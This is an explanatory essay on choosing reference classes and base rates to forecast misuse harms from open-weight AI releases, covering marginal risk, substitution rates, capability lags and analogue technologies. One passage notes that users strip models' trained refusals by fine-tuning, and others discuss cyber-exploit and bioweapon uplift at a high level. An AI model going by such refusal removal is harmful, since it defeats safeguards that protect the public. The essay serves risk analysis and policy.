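# Choosing reference classes when forecasting harms from openly released AI models

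## Open models, base rates and the reference class problem

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A release cannot be undone, so the developer, and any government with a say in the decision, must judge beforehand how much harm may follow, such as sexual abuse imagery, a costly cyberattack or, at worst, a deliberate epidemic. There is little direct experience to judge from, so forecasters look at how often harm followed from older technologies that also spread freely, such as open-source software or published weapons research. The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable is the *reference class*. Two forecasters who start from different classes can reach estimates that are orders of magnitude apart, and the data alone do not show which class is the better choice. Philosophers call this the reference class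 problem.

### What an open-weight release contains

A language model consists of a fairly generic program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. A developer who releases open weights publishes that file, usually on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

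Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Few developers release all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. This difference hardly matters for misuse, because a user needs only the weights to change how a model behaves.

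With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website, app or programming interface and get back only the output. Developers can also choose an option between hosted access and open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists gated access, researcher-only access and staged release, in which access widens step by step while developers and defenders monitor uptake.

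The developer of a hosted model can add safeguards outside the model as well as train them into it. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A developer can publish a screening program along with open weights, but users don't have to run it. With little effort, they can also remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose.

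So a forecast should cover what a determined user could turn the model into. Tests of what the model knows are better evidence of this than tests in which the released version refuses dangerous requests, which are weak evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in hazardous biology and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's frontier closed model. Other open models of the time did about as well, which matters for estimating marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

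Without monitoring, forecasters lack the counts they need to calculate a rate of harm. A hosting company can see how many people use a model and how many requests its filters block. For gpt-oss-120b, the public figure is downloads, which exceed three million a month on Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one person may download the file many times, while a single copy on a server may serve thousands of people. Harms are no easier to count, since a fake image or a piece of malicious code seldom shows which model produced it. Researchers are working on watermarks in the weights and on ways to infer which base model a variant came from. Platforms and companies that run open models for others can still check their customers, but all these methods largely don't cover copies on private machines.

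A forecast for an open model has to cover the whole period in which people might use it, because no one can withdraw the weights once they are public. Suppose that a model brings a 1% chance of some disaster in each year that it stays available. If the developer of a hosted model notices the danger and withdraws it after a year, the total chance is 1%. If the weights are public, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. That figure is too high if the yearly risk falls, as it may when defences improve or a stronger free model removes any reason to misuse the old one, and too low if cheaper hardware and better fine-tuning let more people use the model.

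### Base rates and the two views

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class per unit of exposure, such as house fires per thousand houses per year. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between forecasts that start from a base rate and forecasts that start from the case itself.

Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready in six weeks. Taking the *inside view*, they add up a week to clear the room, two for pipes and wiring, two for the cupboards and a few days for paint. The total is under six weeks, so they feel 90% sure. Taking the *outside view*, they look at the builder's last twenty kitchens and learn that he finished eight of them within six weeks, a base rate of 40%. The builder's record reflects delays that held up earlier jobs but are missing from the family's plan, such as late tiles or a sick electrician.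 A sensible forecast would start near 40% and then move up or down for whatever is unusual about this kitchen, such as cupboards that are already in the garage.

For an open model, the inside view means tracing the steps of an attack, asking who would want to attempt it, where the model would help and what the attacker would still lack. The outside view means counting what followed earlier releases. This requires choosing a reference class, which the family in the kitchen example did without noticing. They might have heard 20% if they had asked about kitchens in houses as old as theirs, or 70% if they had asked about kitchens where nobody has to move the gas pipe.

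### One event, many classes

John Venn, whose *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, imagined statistics showing that a stay in Madeira harms most English people but helps most people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true and both apply to John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite advice about whether he should go. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which is still the usual remedy. For John Smith, that class would be consumptive Englishmen, if reliable figures on them existed.

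The remedy soon gives out, as Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, show with an insurer who wants the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. People identical to Alice in every respect form an empty class. The insurer has to let in people who differ from her, and can group them by age, by weight or by medical history, with a different death rate each time. Stated formally, the problem arises for a case *e* and an outcome *F* when *e* belongs to two classes *S*₁ and *S*₂, neither of which contains the other, and

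Pr(*F* | *S*₁) ≠ Pr(*F* | *S*₂).

Reichenbach's rule is to use the smaller reference class when one contains the other, but it doesn't determine which to use when the two only partly overlap and nobody has data on the overlap.

Roth and Tolbert borrow a puzzle about a rodeo to show how wide the gap can be. Of 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Put together, the counts actually clear him: nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians among ten payers must have a member in common, and only Alfred could be that member. Real reference classes seldom interlock so neatly.)

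Philosophers usually regarded the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that rival views face it too. He found variants of the problem in versions of the classical interpretation (equal shares of the possible outcomes), the logical one (how far evidence supports a statement), the propensity one (a physical tendency) and the subjectivist one (a person's degree of belief). Some versions avoid the problem, but he thought they did so by leaving it unclear why anyone should let probability guide a decision.

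Hájek then split the problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is, and he dissolved it by treating probability as conditional from the start. "Harm, given that this is a release of software" and "harm, given that this is a release of weapons knowledge" are then different quantities that do not contradict each other. The second is which of the conditions a person should go by when acting, and Hájek conceded that this question remains. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had suggested that doctors treat the probability for a single patient as a credence, or degree of belief. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations to rely on, and the doctor must still do that. So must a forecaster who calls a number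 "my credence".

Roth and Tolbert do have good news for anyone who makes thousands of predictions of the same kind, as hospitals and insurers do. Such a forecaster can set two rival statistical models against each other:

1. Collect the cases on which the two models' probabilities differ by more than some margin ε. If they differ that much on at least a share ε of all cases, the disagreement is worth pursuing.
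2. Separate the cases where model A gives the higher figure from those where model B does. At least one of these groups holds a share of ε/2 or more.
3. Within that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the frequency that actually occurred must lie more than ε/2 from at least one of them.
4. Correct the model that missed. Its squared error falls, and since squared error cannot go below zero, the process has to end, with two models that agree on nearly every case.

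To bring two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes on the order of 34,000 observations.

Anyone forecasting the harm from an open release lacks a long record of comparable releases. Lambert's timeline lists eighteen key open-weight releases from LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and they are hardly repeated draws from one population, since the later models can do far more than the early ones. Abusive imagery is common enough to yield many observations, but deliberately started epidemics that kill ten thousand people are not. The decision also usually concerns a single release, and Roth and Tolbert argue that statistics cannot pick the reference class for a single case.

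### Software or weapons: the dispute of July 2026

The choice of reference class has become a political matter because open models are now close to the frontier. Mozilla estimates that they lag the best closed models by about four months on average, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Hedlin cites, estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities in July 2026. Most of the capable open models are Chinese. Washington debated a ban that summer but decided against it.

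On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies and investors published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories reason from open-source software. They say its pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control, and that their successors' code now supports most of the internet and the US military. They expect openness to make AI safer in the same way, because many outsiders can find and repair flaws. They also concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

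Accounts differ on whether OpenAI signed because the list of signatories changed. The first version has 25 names and does not include OpenAI. By 25 July, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* had reported that OpenAI had signed. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Commercial interests partly explain who signed. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every extra model that needs them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. Mozilla, whose figures on open models appear above, also signed.

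Opponents of releasing the most dangerous models had already rejected the comparison with software. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that comparing AI to software, electricity or the printing press understates the threat to national security, and that nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are a better guide. They argue that if someone publishes a "cookbook" for a bioweapon, others can exploit it indefinitely, and that releasing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction would be just as irreversible. They suggest an international agreement not to release any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

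Open-weight models belong to both classes. GLM-5.3 is a file that thousands of programmers can test and adapt, much as they do with open-source code. It is also a capability that nobody can take back, and one that Anthropic called a major cyberattack risk in a September 2026 report. Neither class contains the other, so the problem is the same as in Venn's example of the consumptive Englishman. Neither comparison provides a usable rate, either. The letter gives no count of harms per open-source project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction have been rare, but they partly credit export controls, and a rate observed under controls is a doubtful guide to a release without any.

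In August, Scott Alexander brought an actual base rate into the argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he pointed out that the median number of deaths in non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. He expects small AI-assisted attacks to come before large ones and to frighten governments into acting, though he admits that AI could improve too fast for that. The median is weak evidence for this expectation. If most attempts failed and one in a hundred killed thousands, the median would still be zero, even though nearly all the deaths would come from those rare successes.

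Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter within days. He denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that in biology a capable model might let someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wants rigorous tests before release to settle such questions. This moves towards the inside view, which is useful because tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker. But forecasters still have to choose among past cases to estimate how many people will try, because tests cannot measure that.

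## Stating the harm, the exposure and the comparison

A forecaster needs to know what to count before choosing past cases. One analyst might ask whether anyone will commit a crime with a new open model in its first year, and another whether the model will lead to mass deaths within a decade. The first should look at earlier releases of AI models, and the second at past attempts to kill people with disease. The first may answer 99% and the second 0.1% without disagreeing. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the disagreement over open models to this sort of mismatch, in which researchers analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions. A forecaster can avoid it by first specifying the harm and its threshold, the time window, the exposure unit, and whether the forecast covers all harm done with the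 model or only the harm it adds.

### Harm, window and exposure

"Cyber risk" is too broad to forecast. Kapoor and colleagues point out that finding flaws in software and writing malware are different threats that need separate analyses, yet researchers often lump them together. Setting a threshold narrows the harm further and determines how many past cases there are. Several bioterrorist attacks have killed at least one person, but none has killed 10,000, so a forecaster who sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths has to extrapolate from smaller attacks. A very low threshold is no use either. For example, someone will almost certainly use an image model to make at least one abusive image, so the forecaster has to estimate how many will be made.

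Some forecasters estimate the average harm instead of using a threshold. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, guessed that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his count killed around 30 million. He thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An extra 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000 deaths, so the other 70,000 must come from the "somewhat more" or from other events, including worse pandemics. A cost-benefit analysis needs an average like this, but it is hard to score because it could still be right even if nobody died in the first five years.

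The window should start when the weights become public, which may be well after the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing it, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access in July 2026. The window must be long enough for someone to prepare an attack, but if it is too long, nobody can distinguish the model's effects from those of its successors. The rules also have to cover an attack that begins inside the window and does most of its damage afterwards.

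A base rate also needs a denominator. Forecasters can count harms per release, per year, per million person-years or per attempt, but each unit requires different records. Forecasters who count per release must define a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, while Lambert's timeline lists eighteen key releases, so the same number of harms can give rates more than 10,000 times apart. The unit must also make sense for the older technology. Downloads mean little for knowledge that spread through printed journals. Calendar years are available for every class, but they give a year with a thousand users the same weight as a year with a billion. Attempts would be the best unit for terrorism, but the police and the public never hear of many of them.

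### Total harm and marginal risk

If a fraudster writes phishing emails with a new open model but would otherwise have fooled the same people with last year's model, a forecast of total harm includes his victims and a forecast of marginal risk does not. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is marginal. A commenter on his post used the record since 1900, adjusted to today's population, to estimate that epidemics of all kinds kill about 2.4 million people a year on average. The models would add about 4% to that, and nobody could detect such a change because the number of deaths varies so much from year to year.

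Kapoor and colleagues brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate on open models with a framework of six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked examples is digitally altered intimate imagery:

1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures or of people they know.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
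3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media platforms can remove such images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns.
4. *Look for evidence that open models add risk.* Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. Once they share the tuned model, people without any skill can use it, and there are documented victims.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.* The models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Crackdowns on models tuned for this purpose are feasible.
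6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Offenders can move to encrypted platforms or the dark web whatever the large platforms do.

They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here. They judged the marginal risk low in their other example, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good free tools and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but is doubtful now. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

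Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they did not call the studies wrong. The US Commerce Department's NTIA faced the same problem, and its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* describes quantifying marginal risks and benefits as "extremely difficult".

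Even a well-measured marginal risk does not settle whether to release a model, because the framework leaves out the benefits. Greenblatt advises against campaigning to stop the releases he expects to kill many people, because he thinks open models help outside researchers reduce the larger danger of people losing control of AI.

### Whether small increments add up

Critics can object that judging each release against the last one hides the total increase in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If fifteen releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of some disaster by 5%, every reviewer will find a small marginal risk, but the chance will have doubled.

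The best reply is that marginal risk can be measured against baselines other than the last release. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical ones, such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only through a hosted service. The right baseline depends on who is deciding what. A developer with one model to release can't recall the earlier ones, so it should use the tools already in circulation as its baseline. A government considering a rule for all models above some level of ability should compare a world with those releases to a world without them. Greenblatt does this when he estimates 100,000 deaths relative to a world where nobody releases such weights and the closed models have good safeguards.

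This answers the objection for a sequence of releases, provided that somebody does the second calculation. Simultaneous releases raise a similar difficulty. If two companies plan to release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no harm, because the other release would cause the same harm anyway, even though the two together cause all of it. A forecaster should therefore report two figures whenever a rival's release is part of the baseline, one that takes the rival's decision as given and one that compares releasing both models with releasing neither.

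### What a release adds for different users

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the comparison more exact by asking how long each kind of user would wait for a substitute if the developer kept the model closed. Someone who wants its abilities might steal the weights, train another model on its answers, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival's release. In Commey's model these substitutes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a user still has none after *t* years is then e^(−λt). Releasing the weights at once gives everyone a capability worth *q*, so at time *t* the release has added

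*q* × e^(−λt),

which is the full value of the capability multiplied by the chance that the user would otherwise still lack it. When there are several independent routes, their rates add up. Theft at 0.2 a year, copying at 0.25 and rival releases at 0.5, for example, make 0.95, and the average wait is 1/0.95, or a little over a year.

Commey uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for the many defenders who look after software and networks. Opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get, have a rate near zero. The table's last column sums the formula over five years.

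| User | Rate per year | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years | Extra years of access in the first 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% of *q* | 15% of *q* | 1.0 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% of *q* | 25% of *q* | 1.4 |
| Opportunists | about 0 | nearly all of *q* | nearly all of *q* | nearly 5 |

On these figures, keeping the model closed hinders defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers, and it mainly stops opportunists. But the rates are assumptions that Commey labels as illustrative, and other values reverse the result. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Even with a faster rate, adversaries can gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including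 both waiting times and the number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable. He also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations when the input ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide.

A forecaster also has to estimate the harm that would result from the capability the formula measures. A criminal group that gains 39% may do far more harm than an opportunist who gains all of *q*.

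The assumption most open to doubt is that opportunists find substitutes at a near-zero rate. When a rival developer releases a comparable model, everyone with suitable hardware, including opportunists, gets a substitute on the same day. The opportunists' rate therefore stays near zero only while no other developer releases such a model. A rival release also violates the forecasting model's assumption that users find substitutes independently.

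### How far open models trail closed ones

The wait for a rival's open release is the only part of λ for which there are good data. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December.

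The true gap is probably wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

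For cyberattacks, the best evidence is still the July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older, and about as well on the networks as one nearly seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network result as the weaker of the two. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February.

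Later open models have stayed roughly as far behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered GLM-5.3 in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held", with an open model from November matching a closed one from June. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because the model could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a freely downloadable model had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but the timing fits the other estimates.

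If the average wait were six months, λ would be 2, and releasing a frontier model would add only 14% of *q* after a year, compared with 39% at Commey's rate. Commey warns against calculating λ directly from the lag, because a model's release date is not the date on which a given group can use it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year or less, which is a better guide for someone with a home computer. The lag also doesn't apply when an equally good open model is already available, because a new one then adds next to nothing.

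### Three test questions

The forecasts below cover one open-weight model, M, and any model people derive from it by fine-tuning or other changes. The forecast period starts on the day the weights become public.

1. *Abusive sexual imagery.* In the first twelve months, how many victims per million inhabitants will a named national hotline confirm in sexual images that M generated, counting children and non-consenting adults?
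2. *Cyber incident.* Within five years, will attackers use M in a single cyber incident that costs more than $1 billion?
3. *Deliberate epidemic.* Within five years, will someone use M to start an epidemic on purpose that kills 10,000 people or more?

As worded, these questions are about total harm. M counts as having contributed if it carried out, or gave instructions for, a step that the harm actually depended on. The marginal version of each question has a stricter test. M counts only if the harm would not have happened, or would not have passed the threshold, had M stayed closed and everyone used the best substitute available at the time.

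Investigators can sometimes trace an image to M through data in the file, a seized computer or the website that shared the tuned model. Often they can't, so the forecaster must decide beforehand whether to leave out untraced images or divide them among models in the same proportions as the traced ones. The forecaster can't apply the marginal test to a single image, but can compare the number of victims after the release with the trend before it. If offenders have only switched tools, M's share of the images will rise while the number of victims continues on its earlier trend. This comparison is rough evidence, because other models will have come out in the same year.

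The cyber question counts all the damage from one coordinated campaign as a single incident. Costs include repairs, ransoms and lost business in the year after discovery, in 2026 dollars, but exclude falls in share prices. The forecaster uses the median of the published estimates. If attackers found their way in with M but another free model would have found the same flaw, M contributed to the incident but had no marginal effect. If M's speed turned an $800 million attack into a $1.2 billion one, M caused the attack to cross the billion-dollar threshold but added only $400 million of the loss. The marginal forecast is the chance of any billion-dollar incident with the release minus the chance without it. This can be negative, because defenders use M too and may prevent an incident that would otherwise have happened.

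The death count for the epidemic is the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths in the two years after the first known case. People may dispute for years whether someone started the epidemic on purpose, and the attacker may have destroyed the computer that held the evidence of M's role. The fairest approach is to name a panel in advance, have it give a probability for each of these points, and score forecasters against its judgement. An amateur who had failed before using M would pass the marginal test, but a trained virologist who consulted M would probably have managed without it. Greenblatt raises the harder case of copycats, fearing that news of an early AI-assisted attack could inspire others. An attack by a copycat who never used M falls outside the question as worded, but it belongs in the marginal forecast if the first attack would not have happened without M.

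## Testing whether a past technology is a valid analogue

An open-weight model and a free spreadsheet program are both files that anyone can copy from a website, yet nobody would estimate the risk of an epidemic from the record of spreadsheets. A past technology is a useful analogue if the things that caused or prevented harm in its case would also do so in the model's. A forecaster can check this in four steps:

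1. Write out everything that has to happen between the release and the harm. For a deliberate epidemic, somebody must want to cause one, learn how, obtain or make the pathogen, grow it, and spread it before health authorities react.
2. Mark the steps that the model would make easier, and check that the older technology made the same steps easier.
3. Compare the two on the features that affect how often misuse happens and how bad it gets.
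4. Wherever they differ, write down whether the difference makes the old record too high or too low as a guide to the model. If the differences are large and their direction is unclear, drop the class.

### When publication helps attackers

The features in step 3 come largely from work on scientific publishing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when published research helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the research but could not have done it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people start working on a defence because of the publication, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs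 it.

AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publication often favours the defence. When someone reports a flaw in a program, the vendor can usually write a patch and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Secrecy might not have protected anyone anyway, since attackers could have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point to fields where this reasoning fails. Once a weakness in master-key locks is public, owners have to replace hardware door by door. Vaccines against a pathogen are slow to develop and distribute, and knowing how a nuclear weapon works does little to protect a city from one. AI can resemble these cases because it often exploits people and institutions. For example, a vendor can't issue a patch that makes people less likely to be fooled by a program imitating a relative's voice on the phone.

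Their framework needs two changes for open weights. First, weights are a working tool that attackers can use without having to understand a paper and rebuild what it describes, so less skilled attackers fall within the Goldilocks zone. Second, models have become good at finding software flaws since 2020, which makes patches a real defence against one kind of AI misuse, although each patch closes only one flaw and the model can then look for others.

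### Seven features that move the rate

It helps to break the recorded harm into parts. If *N* people use a technology, a share *a* of them attempt some misuse each year, a share *s* of the attempts succeed, and a share *v* of the successes come to light, then the number of harms on record each year is about

*N* × *a* × *s* × *v*.

With a million users, one attempt per 10,000 users, a 2% success rate and half of all successes discovered, that makes one recorded harm a year. Seven features of a technology affect these quantities, or affect what the forecaster can do with the result:

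1. *Remaining bottlenecks.* Whatever an attacker still needs keeps *s* low. Suppose a model raises the chance of getting the instructions right from 20% to 80%, but only 1% of those who have them can do the laboratory work. Then *s* rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is four times as high and still small. An analogue with fewer bottlenecks than the model has a record that is too high.
2. *Whether defenders can patch.* A cheap fix makes *s* fall soon after the release, so most of the harm comes early. Without one, the rate can stay level or rise as people learn to use the tool.
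3. *Whether release can be reversed.* This affects how many years the rate applies. If somebody could withdraw the older technology or refuse customers, its record will look safer than that of something nobody can recall.
4. *Breadth of use.* More users means a larger *N* and usually more attackers. It also means more people who find and repair problems, so the harm per user can fall while the number of harms grows.
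5. *Speed of substitutes.* Fast substitutes leave total harm much the same but shrink marginal risk.
6. *Largest harm from one misuse.* This determines whether the record could contain the event in question at all. If each misuse hurts one or two people, even a million cases will not reveal the chance of 10,000 deaths. If a single misuse can be catastrophic, the average depends on a few rare cases that a short record probably lacks.
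7. *Whether misuse is visible.* If a quarter of all cases come to light, the true rate is four times the recorded one. Hidden misuse also gives defenders less warning.

Bottlenecks, patching and substitutes correspond to factors in Shevlane and Dafoe, and breadth of use relates to their point about how many people will work on a defence. The other three are included because a forecaster has to turn a historical record into a rate.

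### Scoring five candidates

The table scores five technologies from 0 to 2 on each feature. A score of 0 means the feature tends to keep the harm from a release low, or the record of it complete, and 2 means the opposite. For example, exploit code, software that attacks a known flaw, gets 0 for patching because an update stops it from working. The scores are judgements. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports several scores for exploit code, gene synthesis and AI, but the scores for scientific software and cryptography have less support.

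| Feature | Scientific software | Public cryptography | Exploit code | Gene synthesis | Earlier open AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining bottlenecks | 0: acting on the results takes a laboratory or other equipment | 1: it hides a crime at once, but somebody must still commit the crime | 1: the attacker needs an unpatched target and a way to profit | 0: turning DNA into a live virus takes skill and equipment | 2: a home computer is enough for fake images, a well-documented misuse |
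| Patching | 1: there is no flaw to fix, but controls on materials help | 2: weakening it would expose honest users too | 0: an update closes the flaw | 2: vaccines take months or years | 1: platforms can remove images, but copies survive |
| Reversal | 2: copies remain | 2: the mathematics stays public | 2: copies remain, even once most targets have the patch | 1: firms can refuse orders, but published genomes stay public | 2: copies remain |
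| Breadth of use | 0: mostly trained researchers | 2: nearly everyone with a phone | 1: security testers, hobbyists and criminals | 0: mostly laboratories | 2: anyone with a suitable computer |
| Speed of substitutes | 1: rival programs often exist, but good ones take years to write | 0: any competent programmer can implement published methods | 1: quick to rebuild from a patch, slow if the flaw is secret | 1: other suppliers exist, but making long DNA at home is hard | 0: a comparable model usually follows within months |
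| Largest harm from one misuse | 1: a dangerous design does harm only if someone builds it | 1: it can shield a serious plot but does no damage itself | 1: one computer worm can cost billions of dollars | 2: an epidemic | 0: usually one victim or a small group |
| Visibility | 2: nobody sees a simulation on a private computer | 2: concealment is its purpose | 1: victims notice the damage but may miss the break-in | 1: an outbreak is obvious, but failed attempts are not | 1: images surface but seldom show which model made them |

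Four of the five analogues get the top score for reversal, so the permanence of open weights barely helps in choosing between them. It is still a serious reason for caution.

The model M from the three test questions also needs scores, which depend on the harm. Abusive images require only a computer, and other free models can already make them. Someone planning a billion-dollar cyberattack needs a vulnerable target and, without M, would wait perhaps half a year for a rival model. Someone planning an epidemic would still have to do the laboratory work, but if they succeeded, they could kill thousands before a vaccine was ready. In the order of the table's rows, M scores 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1 for imagery; 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 for the cyber incident; and 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 for the epidemic. Adding up the differences between M's scores and each technology's gives a rough distance, where 0 is a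 perfect match.

| Distance from M | Abusive imagery | Cyber incident | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific software | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Public cryptography | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Exploit code | 5 | **2** | 5 |
| Gene synthesis | 9 | 6 | **3** |
| Earlier open AI models | **0** | 3 | 6 |

For the same model, the best analogue is earlier AI releases for the first question, exploit code for the second and gene synthesis for the third. The perfect match for imagery is unsurprising, because the scores for earlier AI models are mostly about fake images. Exploit code and gene synthesis each lead by only one point, so a forecaster who disagreed with one score could produce a tie.

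Cryptography ranks second or ties for second on every question. Like M, it is permanent and popular, and its middling scores are never far from any of the others. But it provides secrecy, whereas M would help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. Cryptography is therefore a poor analogue for those harms whatever its total, which is why the totals can't replace the second step of the procedure.

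The forecaster can use the remaining differences to decide which way to adjust. Far fewer people use gene synthesis than would use M, and its suppliers can turn customers away, so its record probably understates the risk of an open release. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* adds that biology has mandatory disease reporting and clear laboratory safety standards, which AI largely lacks. Exploit code loses much of its value once people install the patch, so its harms should fade faster than M's.

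### Narrow classes and broad ones

A strict test of likeness leaves few cases to compare. This difficulty arose in *United States v. Shonubi*, in which a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried on seven trips before the one on which he was caught. The estimate used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a bridge toll collector, but nobody proposed using toll collectors as the reference class.

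Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, uses this case to correct Hans Reichenbach's advice to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A forecaster should narrow the class only by features relevant to the outcome, and the ideal class contains the cases that share all of them. People can learn which features are relevant from correlations in the data or from knowledge of causes. There is too little data on open releases to show much about which features are relevant, so the seven features are based on knowledge of causes. Franklin wants experts to challenge such prior knowledge, as lawyers cross-examine a witness, because people have persistent biases, such as overweighting very rare disasters.

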